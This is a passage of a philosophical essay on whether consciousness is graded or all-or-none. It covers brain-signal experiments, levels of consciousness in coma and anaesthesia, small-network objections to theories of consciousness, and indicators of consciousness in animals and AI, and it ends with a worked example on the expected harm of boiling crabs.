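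In the passive session, a large wave called the P300 disappeared. It now seems to reflect the decision about what to report, though many researchers had considered it a sign of consciousness. Other late activity remained and still split into two states. At random moments, the researchers asked participants what was on their minds. Participants answered "the sound" about 19 per cent of the time, and their preceding brain activity predicted when they would give that answer.

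This is strong evidence that the switch isn't just a by-product of deciding how to answer. Seven other people who did only the passive session showed the same pattern, so it can't be a habit picked up in the active session. Five more showed it with pure tones, which suggests it isn't limited to speech. The passive session still relied on occasional reports, because without any, nobody could have connected the brain activity to what people were aware of.

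The audibility ratings are less convincing. Near the threshold, they fell into one group around zero and another above the middle of the scale. But participants were told to choose zero if they heard no sound, the left half if they were unsure whether a vowel was present, and the right half if they were sure it was. The gap between the groups may therefore show only that people were seldom unsure. This can't explain the split in the passive session, where people gave no such ratings.

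When people heard a vowel, their late brain activity increased with the vowel's strength. So hearing seems to have a threshold and to come in degrees above it. But Sergent and colleagues found a switch in one set of brain processes, and we need a further reason to think that experience begins when these processes do.

*Early Local Activity in Temporal Areas Reflects Graded Content of Visual Perception* found that an early brain response to a visual stimulus changed with people's ratings on the four-point Perceptual Awareness Scale. *Weak experiences sufficient for creating illusory figures* cites magnetic recordings in which this early response, which came before the all-or-none waves, was the best predictor of what people saw and how clearly. If experience is local feedback in the visual system, as one theory holds, the early signal is the important one and experience is probably graded.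 Another theory holds that experience is the sharing of information across the brain, in which case the later signal matters and experience is all-or-none. Both signals occur in the same people, so recording them more precisely won't tell us which theory is right.

Even the late switch appears gradual in Dehaene's slides. Brain responses to seen and missed words diverge at around 270 milliseconds, but the difference becomes all-or-none only in the wave at 436 milliseconds. If experience is identical to the process behind these waves, there might be a stage of more than 100 milliseconds in which experience is neither clearly present nor clearly absent. But the recordings are averages over many trials, so an abrupt switch that happened at slightly different times on different trials would also look gradual.

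### Anaesthesia, drowsiness and coma

Everyone in these experiments was already conscious, like Tye's volunteer with the headphones, so the results show very little about how experience starts in someone who has none. To learn about that, researchers would have to study people who are falling asleep, going under an anaesthetic or coming out of a coma.

Doctors often describe such people as having a higher or lower level of consciousness. With the Glasgow Coma Scale, for example, they score how well a patient opens her eyes, speaks and moves, and add up the points. A patient who opens her eyes spontaneously (4 points), makes no sound (1) and bends her arm abnormally when something hurts (3) scores 8. So does a patient who keeps her eyes shut (1), makes sounds that aren't words (2) and reaches towards the source of the pain (5). The total helps doctors decide how urgently someone needs help,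 but it would be odd to conclude from it that the two patients have equal amounts of experience.

Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016) that we can't rank people by how conscious they are, the way we can by age or height. Global states of consciousness, such as drowsiness and light anaesthesia, differ in several ways. Some limit what a person can experience, so that she might hear a voice but not understand it. Others mainly limit what she can do with her experiences, such as remember them, reason about them or act on them.

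Suppose we gave a dreamer 8 for the richness of her experience and 2 for her control over her thoughts and actions, and gave a drowsy person 4 and 6. If richness has weight w and control has weight 1 − w, the dreamer gets the higher total when

8w + 2(1 − w) > 4w + 6(1 − w)

which is true whenever w is greater than one half. Nothing about the dreamer or the drowsy person tells us what w should be. We could still say that someone who scored higher than another person on every dimension was in a higher state overall, but many pairs of states wouldn't be like that.

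This supports Sloman's objection to treating consciousness as a matter of degree, since an ability such as memory can vary in amount even if a whole mind can't. It also helps doctors, who can ask what a patient can understand and remember instead of how conscious she is. But researchers haven't agreed on how many dimensions there are, or on whether to define them by what people experience or by what people can do. Hohwy and Koroma, in *On different ways of being conscious*, discuss a version in which global states are different modes of being conscious, which leaves much the same choice open.

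The argument about dimensions doesn't show that consciousness itself can be partly present. In Medical Xpress' *Changing our understanding of consciousness* (2016), Hohwy said, "You're always either conscious or not conscious." He said that how much a person is conscious of varies, as does what she does with it. He could be right, but a patient might also gradually lose understanding, control and sensation until it was unclear whether she had any experience left. A model with several dimensions allows for both possibilities.

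*Do we need a theory-based assessment of consciousness* defends a view like Hohwy's for patients with brain injuries. It argues that a person is either fully aware or unaware of something, and that changes in wakefulness only make consciousness look graded. One of its reasons is that introspection gives no evidence of degrees of consciousness. This is weak evidence against borderline states because, as Schwitzgebel argued, we wouldn't expect to be able to introspect or remember one even if we had been in it. A patient coming round from an anaesthetic may also have had experiences and forgotten them.

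When a patient can't report what she experiences, researchers have to choose which brain signal to rely on. Sergent and colleagues propose playing sounds of different strengths to patients who can't communicate and looking for the split in their late brain activity. This is a promising test for people whom existing tests might miss, because they wouldn't have to understand instructions or carry out a task. If the split appeared, it would be some evidence that the patient was hearing the sounds. If it didn't, she might still have experiences, because a damaged brain may support hearing without producing the split that occurs in healthy young adults. *Weak experiences sufficient for creating illusory figures* points out that studies of infants and patients have looked specifically for all-or-none signals, and suggests that graded ones may be better markers.

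## Applying the conditions to animals, small networks and machines

A doctor who plays sounds to an unresponsive patient can assume that the patient has a human brain. Crabs and computer programs don't have one, so judging whether they are conscious requires a condition that holds outside the cases it came from. One way to test such a condition is to apply it to something its supporters never had in mind and see whether they accept the result.

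### Very small networks

*Consciousness & the small network argument* (Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner, 2007) considers several theories and, for each one, describes a very small network of neurons that has the feature that supposedly accounts for consciousness.

| Proposed feature | A small network that has it |
|---|---|
| Signals that travel back as well as forward (recurrence) | Two neurons connected to each other |
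| Neurons that fire in synchrony | Three connected neurons |
| A loop between perceiving and acting | Two neurons, a sensor and a switch, as in a thermostat |
| Neurons that compete until the winner settles into a stable exchange with its inputs | Seven neurons: three competitors, three inputs and one for control |
| High complexity, on a measure from 1998 | Nine neurons in three groups of three |

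The last case took the most ingenuity. The measure, by Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman, favours a group of neurons that interact strongly with one another, interact weakly with the rest and have many possible states. Herzog and colleagues therefore make the links between their three groups very weak and let each neuron take any of 2^p states, which p binary digits describe. The three neurons in a group agree on the first digit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in 50, on the third in 25, and so on. Since 100 + 50 + 25 + ... never reaches 200, they can agree on any number of digits in less than 200 milliseconds. (No real neuron could keep voting faster and faster, but the measure doesn't rule it out.)

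The argument about each theory then goes like this.

1. According to the theory, any system with feature F is conscious.
2. This small network has F.
3. This small network isn't conscious.
4. So F isn't sufficient for consciousness.

Herzog and colleagues think each of these features is probably part of a minimal sufficient condition for consciousness, as a bulb is part of what a lamp needs to light a room, but that something still has to be added.

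Premise 3 is the weak point, because nobody knows how to test two neurons for experience. Herzog and colleagues rely on most people not wanting to call such a network conscious. Realists such as Chalmers can't easily insist that it isn't, because they think someone could know everything about how a system works and still not know whether it has experiences. People who think a full description settles the matter can be much more confident about two neurons, since the description is so short, but they are also the least likely to want a theory of what makes things conscious.

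The argument works better as a test of consistency. If a theorist says that recurrence is sufficient for consciousness and that two recurrently connected neurons obviously have no experiences, she has to give up one of these claims, though the argument doesn't show which.

### A global workspace with four neurons

According to global workspace theory, broadcasting is the crucial feature. In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) argue that two outlying neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace would meet the theory's criteria.

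One such network has two outlying neurons, one that responds to light and one that responds to touch. Its workspace also has two neurons, one for each kind of signal. Each workspace neuron excites itself, so it stays active after the signal stops, and inhibits the other, so only one can remain active. Each sends its output back to both outlying neurons.

Suppose a light of strength 8 arrives together with a touch of strength 5. Both workspace neurons begin to fire, but the one for light fires harder and silences the one for touch. The light neuron keeps firing after the light goes off, and both outlying neurons receive its signal. So the network has specialized parts that compete for a workspace, which holds one content at a time and sends it to the rest of the system.

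This is a toy model, a system deliberately reduced to its essential features. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, argues that building such models is a good way to learn what a theory really claims. She has helped to develop integrated information theory, a rival of the workspace theory, so she isn't a neutral judge, but it is fair of her to ask workspace theorists whether they think this network is conscious.

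Researchers who build small network models of conscious processing generally don't claim that the models are conscious. In *Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) used a simulation to study why people can fail to notice something obvious while they are busy with something else. They called it "a minimal network" and highly simplified, and they hoped it would clarify processes in the brain. Albantakis quotes an earlier paper in which Dehaene and colleagues warned that their workspace model wasn't an exhaustive description of a conscious workspace. These caveats are reasonable for a simulation, but they leave open what the researchers would have to add to make one conscious.

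Following the philosopher Jonathan Birch, Albantakis distinguishes two readings of the theory. On the cautious reading, global broadcast is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adult humans. This avoids the problem of the four-neuron network, but the theory then can't be used to judge whether crabs or computers are conscious. On the ambitious reading, competition for a workspace and the capacity for global broadcast are evidence of consciousness in any system, so the theory applies to crabs and computers but also to the four-neuron network.

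A workspace theorist could object that reaching two neurons is hardly a *global* broadcast, since in a person the signal reaches systems for memory, planning and speech, among others. She would then have to decide how many such systems are enough, and Carruthers, who accepts the theory, thinks that no fact settles this for anything other than a mature human.

Doerig and colleagues point out that large systems also contain too many workspaces. Billions of overlapping groups of neurons in one brain have the right architecture, and the immune system arguably does too, since it broadcasts signals. If having a workspace is sufficient for consciousness, it is hard to see why a person has one stream of experience rather than billions.

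Doerig and colleagues find a similar choice in higher-order thought theory. If any second stage of processing that represents the first counts as a thought about it, a simple two-stage program is conscious. If the second stage has to be a thought of the kind people have, researchers need to explain which features of human thinking matter before they can look for them in other animals. They compare the second option to explaining Microsoft Word by pointing to the software and hardware of one Windows computer. That computer is sufficient to run Word, but researchers couldn't learn which other machines can run it by studying that computer alone.

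### Accepting the result

A theorist can reply that the small network is conscious, though only slightly. Tononi and Koch say this about the photodiode, and Herzog and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Victor Lamme as saying it about small recurrent networks. Albantakis thinks supporters of any complete theory will have to say something similar. If a theory gives conditions that are really sufficient, some system is the simplest one that meets them, and the theory's supporters must call that system conscious, however odd that seems.

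She is right about the logic, but the simplest conscious system needn't be tiny. If the true condition required a working memory, a model of the body and a few dozen other things, that system might be as complicated as a bee.

Accepting the result raises the question of how to count experiences. Herzog and colleagues imagine connecting two networks of three neurons, each with its own experience. There might then be one experience, two, or a new one for every loop in the combined network. Integrated information theory at least has a rule for settling this, based on maxima of Φ. Doerig and colleagues reply that the rule might imply that only the whole universe is conscious, because a system always has at least as much Φ as any part of it. That premise seems mistaken, since Tononi and Koch's five small circuits each have a higher Φ than the system they form.

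A better objection from Doerig and colleagues is that no data constrain what anyone says about small networks. Other measures fit the theory's starting assumptions as well as Φ does and give very different results. Extending a theory beyond the data isn't a mistake in itself. Physicists do it when they describe the centre of a star, where nobody has made measurements, but they use a theory that has beaten its rivals where measurements are possible. No theory of consciousness has yet done that. If two of them fit the data from adult humans equally well but disagree about a network of three neurons, nobody has a way to choose between them.

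### Adding conditions

Most theorists would rather add a condition that small networks don't meet. Size, the obvious candidate, doesn't seem to be enough. Herzog and colleagues describe 10 billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, and it is hard to see why these would be conscious if three neurons in a line aren't. Requiring attention doesn't help much, because a second small group of cells can supply it through one extra input. Requiring cognition doesn't clearly rule out simple systems either, since a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people do.

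Albantakis calls it unscientific to add a requirement only to avoid an uncomfortable result, if it explains nothing further. This is a good rule, but not every addition breaks it. Someone who learns that a bulb alone doesn't light a room can reasonably add "and current", because she can switch the current off and see what happens. Adding a condition for consciousness is also reasonable if researchers can find cases where only that condition is missing and check whether experience is missing too, as they sometimes can in humans. Doerig and colleagues warn that the new ingredient may explain more than the original theory did.

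Requiring several capacities instead of one feature leaves the same problem. The four-neuron network detects light, keeps a signal going after the light goes and lets one signal through while suppressing another, so it has perception, memory and attention of a sort. A fifth neuron that fires whenever the workspace is active would monitor the network's own state. With a sixth that makes it withdraw from touch, the network would treat touch as bad. It would have all five components from the earlier table, and any four were enough to meet the condition.

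Hardly anyone will accept this, and the natural objection is that people don't use "memory" to mean a signal that lingers for a moment. So anyone who states the condition also has to state amounts. She could set them high, just as a cautious person might require ten thousand grains for a heap. The condition would then be safely sufficient, but it wouldn't help us decide whether crabs are conscious.

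### Refusing the question

The third response is to deny that the question of whether the small network is conscious has any answer beyond a description of what the network does. The network holds a signal, sends it to two places, and does hardly anything else. Someone who accepts the argument from the half-built car will say that there is nothing more to find out, and that workspace theorists have discovered something about how human brains handle information, not an ingredient that makes things conscious wherever it occurs.

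Unlike the other responses, this one doesn't require anyone to believe that a thermostat has experiences or to look for a missing condition. But anyone who accepts it has to give up the hope that a theory based on humans will settle harder cases. It also can't persuade a realist, who thinks the network either is or isn't conscious even if nobody can find out which. The response needn't apply to every case. Someone might think that the word "conscious" clearly applies to a chimpanzee and clearly doesn't apply to four neurons, but that there is no definite answer about whether it applies to a crab.

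### From conditions to indicators

The small networks are why many researchers now look for indicators of consciousness instead of sufficient conditions. An indicator only has to be more common among conscious systems than among others. Suppose someone thinks an animal has a 10 per cent probability of being conscious, then finds that it has a feature four times as common in conscious animals as in others. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31 per cent. Finding the same feature in a tiny network wouldn't refute her, because she never claimed that the feature was sufficient for consciousness.

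But to measure the "four times" figure, she would need a sample of animals she already knew were conscious and another she knew weren't.

Muehlhauser (2017) faced this problem on a large scale in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that wanted to know which beings deserve moral concern. He collected dozens of suggested signs of consciousness, from brain mass to grief and tool use, and began to fill in a table for humans, chimpanzees, cows, chickens, trout, crabs, fruit flies, bacteria and the nerve cells in the human gut, which can run digestion by themselves.

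The table shows how weak many indicators are. Bacteria and the gut both get a tentative yes for having receptors that detect harm. Slime moulds, which have no neurons, can store memories and solve mazes. Short computer programs have many of the features too. People can also do complicated things while apparently unaware of them. Muehlhauser quotes the neurologist Antonio Damasio on a patient who froze in mid-sentence during a seizure, then picked up a cup, drank from it and walked to the door. The patient showed no expression and did not reply when Damasio called his name.

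He borrows an example from the philosopher Gary Varner to explain why counting similarities doesn't work. Turkeys and cattle are both warm-blooded, both have limited stereoscopic vision, and people eat both. Turkeys hatch from eggs, but that doesn't make it likely that cattle do. We know which similarities matter here because we understand how animals reproduce. We don't have a comparable understanding of consciousness, so we don't know which similarities between a person and a crab are evidence that the crab is conscious.

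Muehlhauser assumes that consciousness has a fuzzy boundary, both between animals and within one mind. He expects the concept to break down eventually into many capacities that vary separately, and he says he organizes his report around it reluctantly. He still looks for necessary and sufficient conditions, which makes sense as long as there are clear cases, but he wants them to be informative. Having a human brain and describing one's experiences in detail is very good evidence of consciousness, but it doesn't help him decide whether fish are conscious. Processing information of some kind is probably necessary, but even bacteria do that, so this condition rules out very little.

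Of the candidates, he examines most closely the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which many doctors and scientists have treated as the organ of consciousness. Supporters argue that people are aware of activity in some parts of the cortex but not elsewhere, and that experience disappears when disease or injury destroys certain cortical functions. Even if both claims are true, they show only what humans need for consciousness. An animal without a cortex might use something else to do the same job, as Bayne and Shea suggest the octopus might.

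Muehlhauser found that studies of humans had not confidently shown any informative condition to be necessary or sufficient for consciousness, or any feature to be a strong indicator of it. He still gives probabilities, which he calls "made-up". He finds it hard to justify a probability below 5 per cent for any creature with at least about 100 times as many neurons as the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302, or above 95 per cent for any non-human animal, including chimpanzees. These limits are not measurements, and they are very wide because the indicators settle so little.

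### Signs of pain or parts of it

Researchers who study animal pain use the same approach with a narrower list. Muehlhauser's table includes many of their criteria, such as guarding a wound, learning to avoid what caused an injury, behaving more normally after a painkiller, and giving something up to get one. Each criterion is meant to rule out a simple reflex. An animal that pulls its leg away from a hot plate might be acting by reflex, but a reflex doesn't explain why it would give something up for a painkiller an hour later.

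Tomasik's objection to the table by Sneddon and colleagues was that such behaviours are parts of pain, not signs of something else. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he applies this objection to their remark about insects. They say that insects may behave as if an injury bothers them, with complex and lasting effects, but that lasting changes in sensitivity or advanced sensory processing could produce this behaviour "without any internal mental states". Tomasik replies that advanced sensory processing is one component of mental states. Insects combine information from their senses in a rudimentary way, and he thinks mental states in mammals are a more sophisticated version of this.

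If he is right, we can use indicators without believing in an essence, as long as we say which process they are supposed to indicate. Dark clouds are evidence of rain, which is a separate event. Wheels are part of a car, so nobody treats them as evidence that a car is also present, but they can be evidence of the car's other parts. Someone who sees wheels under a dust sheet has good reason to expect an engine. In the same way, a crab that guards a wound gives us some reason to expect other processes that we can't observe, such as a lasting signal that changes many of its decisions at once.

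### Machines

In 2023, Butlin, Long and colleagues drew up a list of indicators of consciousness in AI systems. As Albantakis notes, they assumed computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. So although they don't say that any single indicator is sufficient, they do assume that some computation is.

An estimate of how likely a system is to be conscious should take account of doubts about functionalism as well as the system's indicators. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident in functionalism and thinks that, if it is true, a certain program's indicators make it 50 per cent likely to be conscious. If she also thinks the program can't be conscious otherwise, her overall estimate should be 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. Finding more indicators on the list could not raise that estimate above 60 per cent.

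Supporters of integrated information theory reject the assumption. Albantakis describes a toy model in which an ordinary computer simulates a small, highly integrated system. The computer gives the same outputs, but its parts affect one another very differently, so according to the theory it doesn't share the experience of the system it simulates.

Doerig and colleagues use the "unfolding argument" against theories of this type. Mathematicians have proved that a network whose signals only move forward can imitate the inputs and outputs of any network with feedback, to any desired accuracy. If surgeons replaced a patient's visual cortex with such a forward-only network, she would press the same buttons and say that nothing had changed. If experience requires feedback, she would have lost her visual experience, but no experiment on her behaviour could reveal the loss. Doerig and colleagues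 conclude that such theories are outside science.

Albantakis replies that healthy adults can check reports against their own experience, and that the altered patient would lack what makes reports trustworthy. This shows that the theory could be true, but other people would still have only the patient's word, which would be the same either way. We are in the same position with a machine from the start.

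Engineers can also build a machine to match a list of indicators. A feature that was rare among unconscious systems when researchers chose it as an indicator may become common among them once people copy it, and it is then much weaker evidence of consciousness. Animals don't raise this difficulty because they didn't evolve to match a list.

In his 2026 manuscript, Schwitzgebel argues that we will make thousands or millions of disputably conscious AI systems before we know whether they are conscious. He supports this partly by showing how widely experts disagree. In 2017 Dehaene and two colleagues, one a leading defender of higher-order theory, argued that self-driving cars could be conscious with a few fairly simple changes, though on Albantakis's account they left open whether such machines would have experiences. In 2023 Chalmers estimated about a 25 per cent chance of conscious AI within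 ten years, and Butlin's group saw no obvious technological barrier to it. Block, Anil Seth and others think it is far off, if it is possible at all. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100.

Schwitzgebel uses expert opinion of this kind only to show that neither answer is obvious, and it does show that. He assumes that the experts disagree about substance and not about how to apply the word "conscious" to facts they all accept. This is probably true of most of them, because they disagree about which processes matter and what the machines will be able to do. But they could agree about all of that and still disagree about how to apply the word.

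### Deciding what to care about

Many people ask whether crabs and machines are conscious because they want to know how to treat them. If there is no fact about whether a crab has experiences, they will have to decide how to treat it on other grounds.

Tomasik thinks we can decide directly which processes to care about, and how much. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he argues that we would lose nothing morally important if we described minds only in physical terms. We could still listen to what people say about their suffering, find the brain activity behind it and look for similar activity elsewhere. He thinks we might even find processes worth caring about in our own brains that never reach the parts that produce speech. Because these processes come in degrees, moral concern would too.

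Muehlhauser shares much of this view, but he separates scientific questions about consciousness from moral ones, which Tomasik partly combines. He therefore refuses to define consciousness as whatever processing he cares about. He would like to learn how the various processes work before deciding which of them matter.

One worry about Tomasik's view is that it would leave moral concern without a basis. Most people think that if boiling a crab is wrong, it is wrong because it hurts the crab, so they want to find out whether it does and act accordingly. If Tomasik is right, they can find out everything that happens in the crab and will still have to choose how much it matters, and someone who chooses not to care hasn't made a mistake about the crab.

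This is a real drawback, but a realist doesn't escape it completely. Suppose she learns that trout, pigs and people all have experiences. Muehlhauser asks how she should then choose between helping 10,000 trout, 1,000 pigs or 100 people for the same money. Knowing that all of them are conscious doesn't answer this. Unlike Tomasik, she can say that a being without experiences can't be hurt at all, but she also has to decide a good deal for herself.

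People also cared about one another's pain long before anyone had a theory of it. Even if pain turns out to have no hidden essence, we will still have reason to call an ambulance for someone with a broken leg. But our habits of concern give no clear guidance about creatures that are unlike us.

### Stunning a thousand crabs

Muehlhauser mentions a video of a crab tearing off its own claw. The crab looked nonchalant to him, and his first thought was that it couldn't be conscious. Then he wondered whether a crab in agony might look just like that. His table lists the crab as having a central nervous system and, tentatively, nerve cells that detect harm. He found no data on whether crabs can monitor their own uncertainty.

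Suppose a cook has to boil a thousand such crabs and could buy a machine that stuns them first. Count the harm of boiling one crab that is fully conscious as 1. The machine costs as much as it would take to prevent harms of 150 elsewhere. (All the figures here are invented.)

Anna believes crabs either have experiences or lack them, and puts the probability that they have them at 10 per cent, so she expects a harm of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. Ben thinks he knows enough about how crabs work and that there is no further fact to find. He gives what goes on in a crab a tenth of the concern he would give to a clear case of pain, so he also arrives at 100. Since 100 is less than 150, neither buys the machine.

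Now someone offers a test, at a cost of 20, that would show for certain whether crabs have experiences. If they do, Anna will buy the machine and prevent a harm of 1,000 for 150. The test is therefore worth

0.1 × (1,000 − 150) − 20 = 65

to her, and she should pay for it. Ben shouldn't, because he thinks there is nothing for the test to find.

They may also disagree without the test. Anna might have a rule never to take more than a 5 per cent risk of doing something terrible. Boiling a thousand conscious animals would be terrible, so by this rule she has to buy the machine even though the expected harm is only 100. The rule gives Ben no reason to buy it, because he thinks he is certain to do a fairly small wrong rather than running a 10 per cent risk of a great one.

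The difference can also count against helping the crabs. Suppose a donor can pay either to stun the thousand crabs or to spare a hundred people a harm of 1 each. If she thinks like Ben, the two options are equally good. If she thinks like Anna and wants to be sure of achieving something, she will help the people, because she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that stunning the crabs does no good.

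Someone could combine the two approaches. She might think there is a 5 per cent chance that crabs are clearly conscious and a 25 per cent chance that they are borderline cases, and give a borderline case a fifth of full concern. Her figure for the harm is again 100, since (0.05 + 0.25 × 0.2) × 1,000 = 100. A test that told her whether crabs are clearly conscious, borderline or not conscious would be worth 35 after its cost, which is less than it was worth to Anna but still enough to justify buying it.

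Ben's approach also has a difficulty, because no discovery about crabs could show whether he chose the right weight. A friend who agrees with him about every fact could give crabs a fifth of full concern instead of a tenth, count the harm as 200 and buy the machine. Anna could have the same disagreement with someone who put the probability at 20 per cent. In principle a test would settle it, but nobody has such a test, so for now they can't settle it by studying crabs either.
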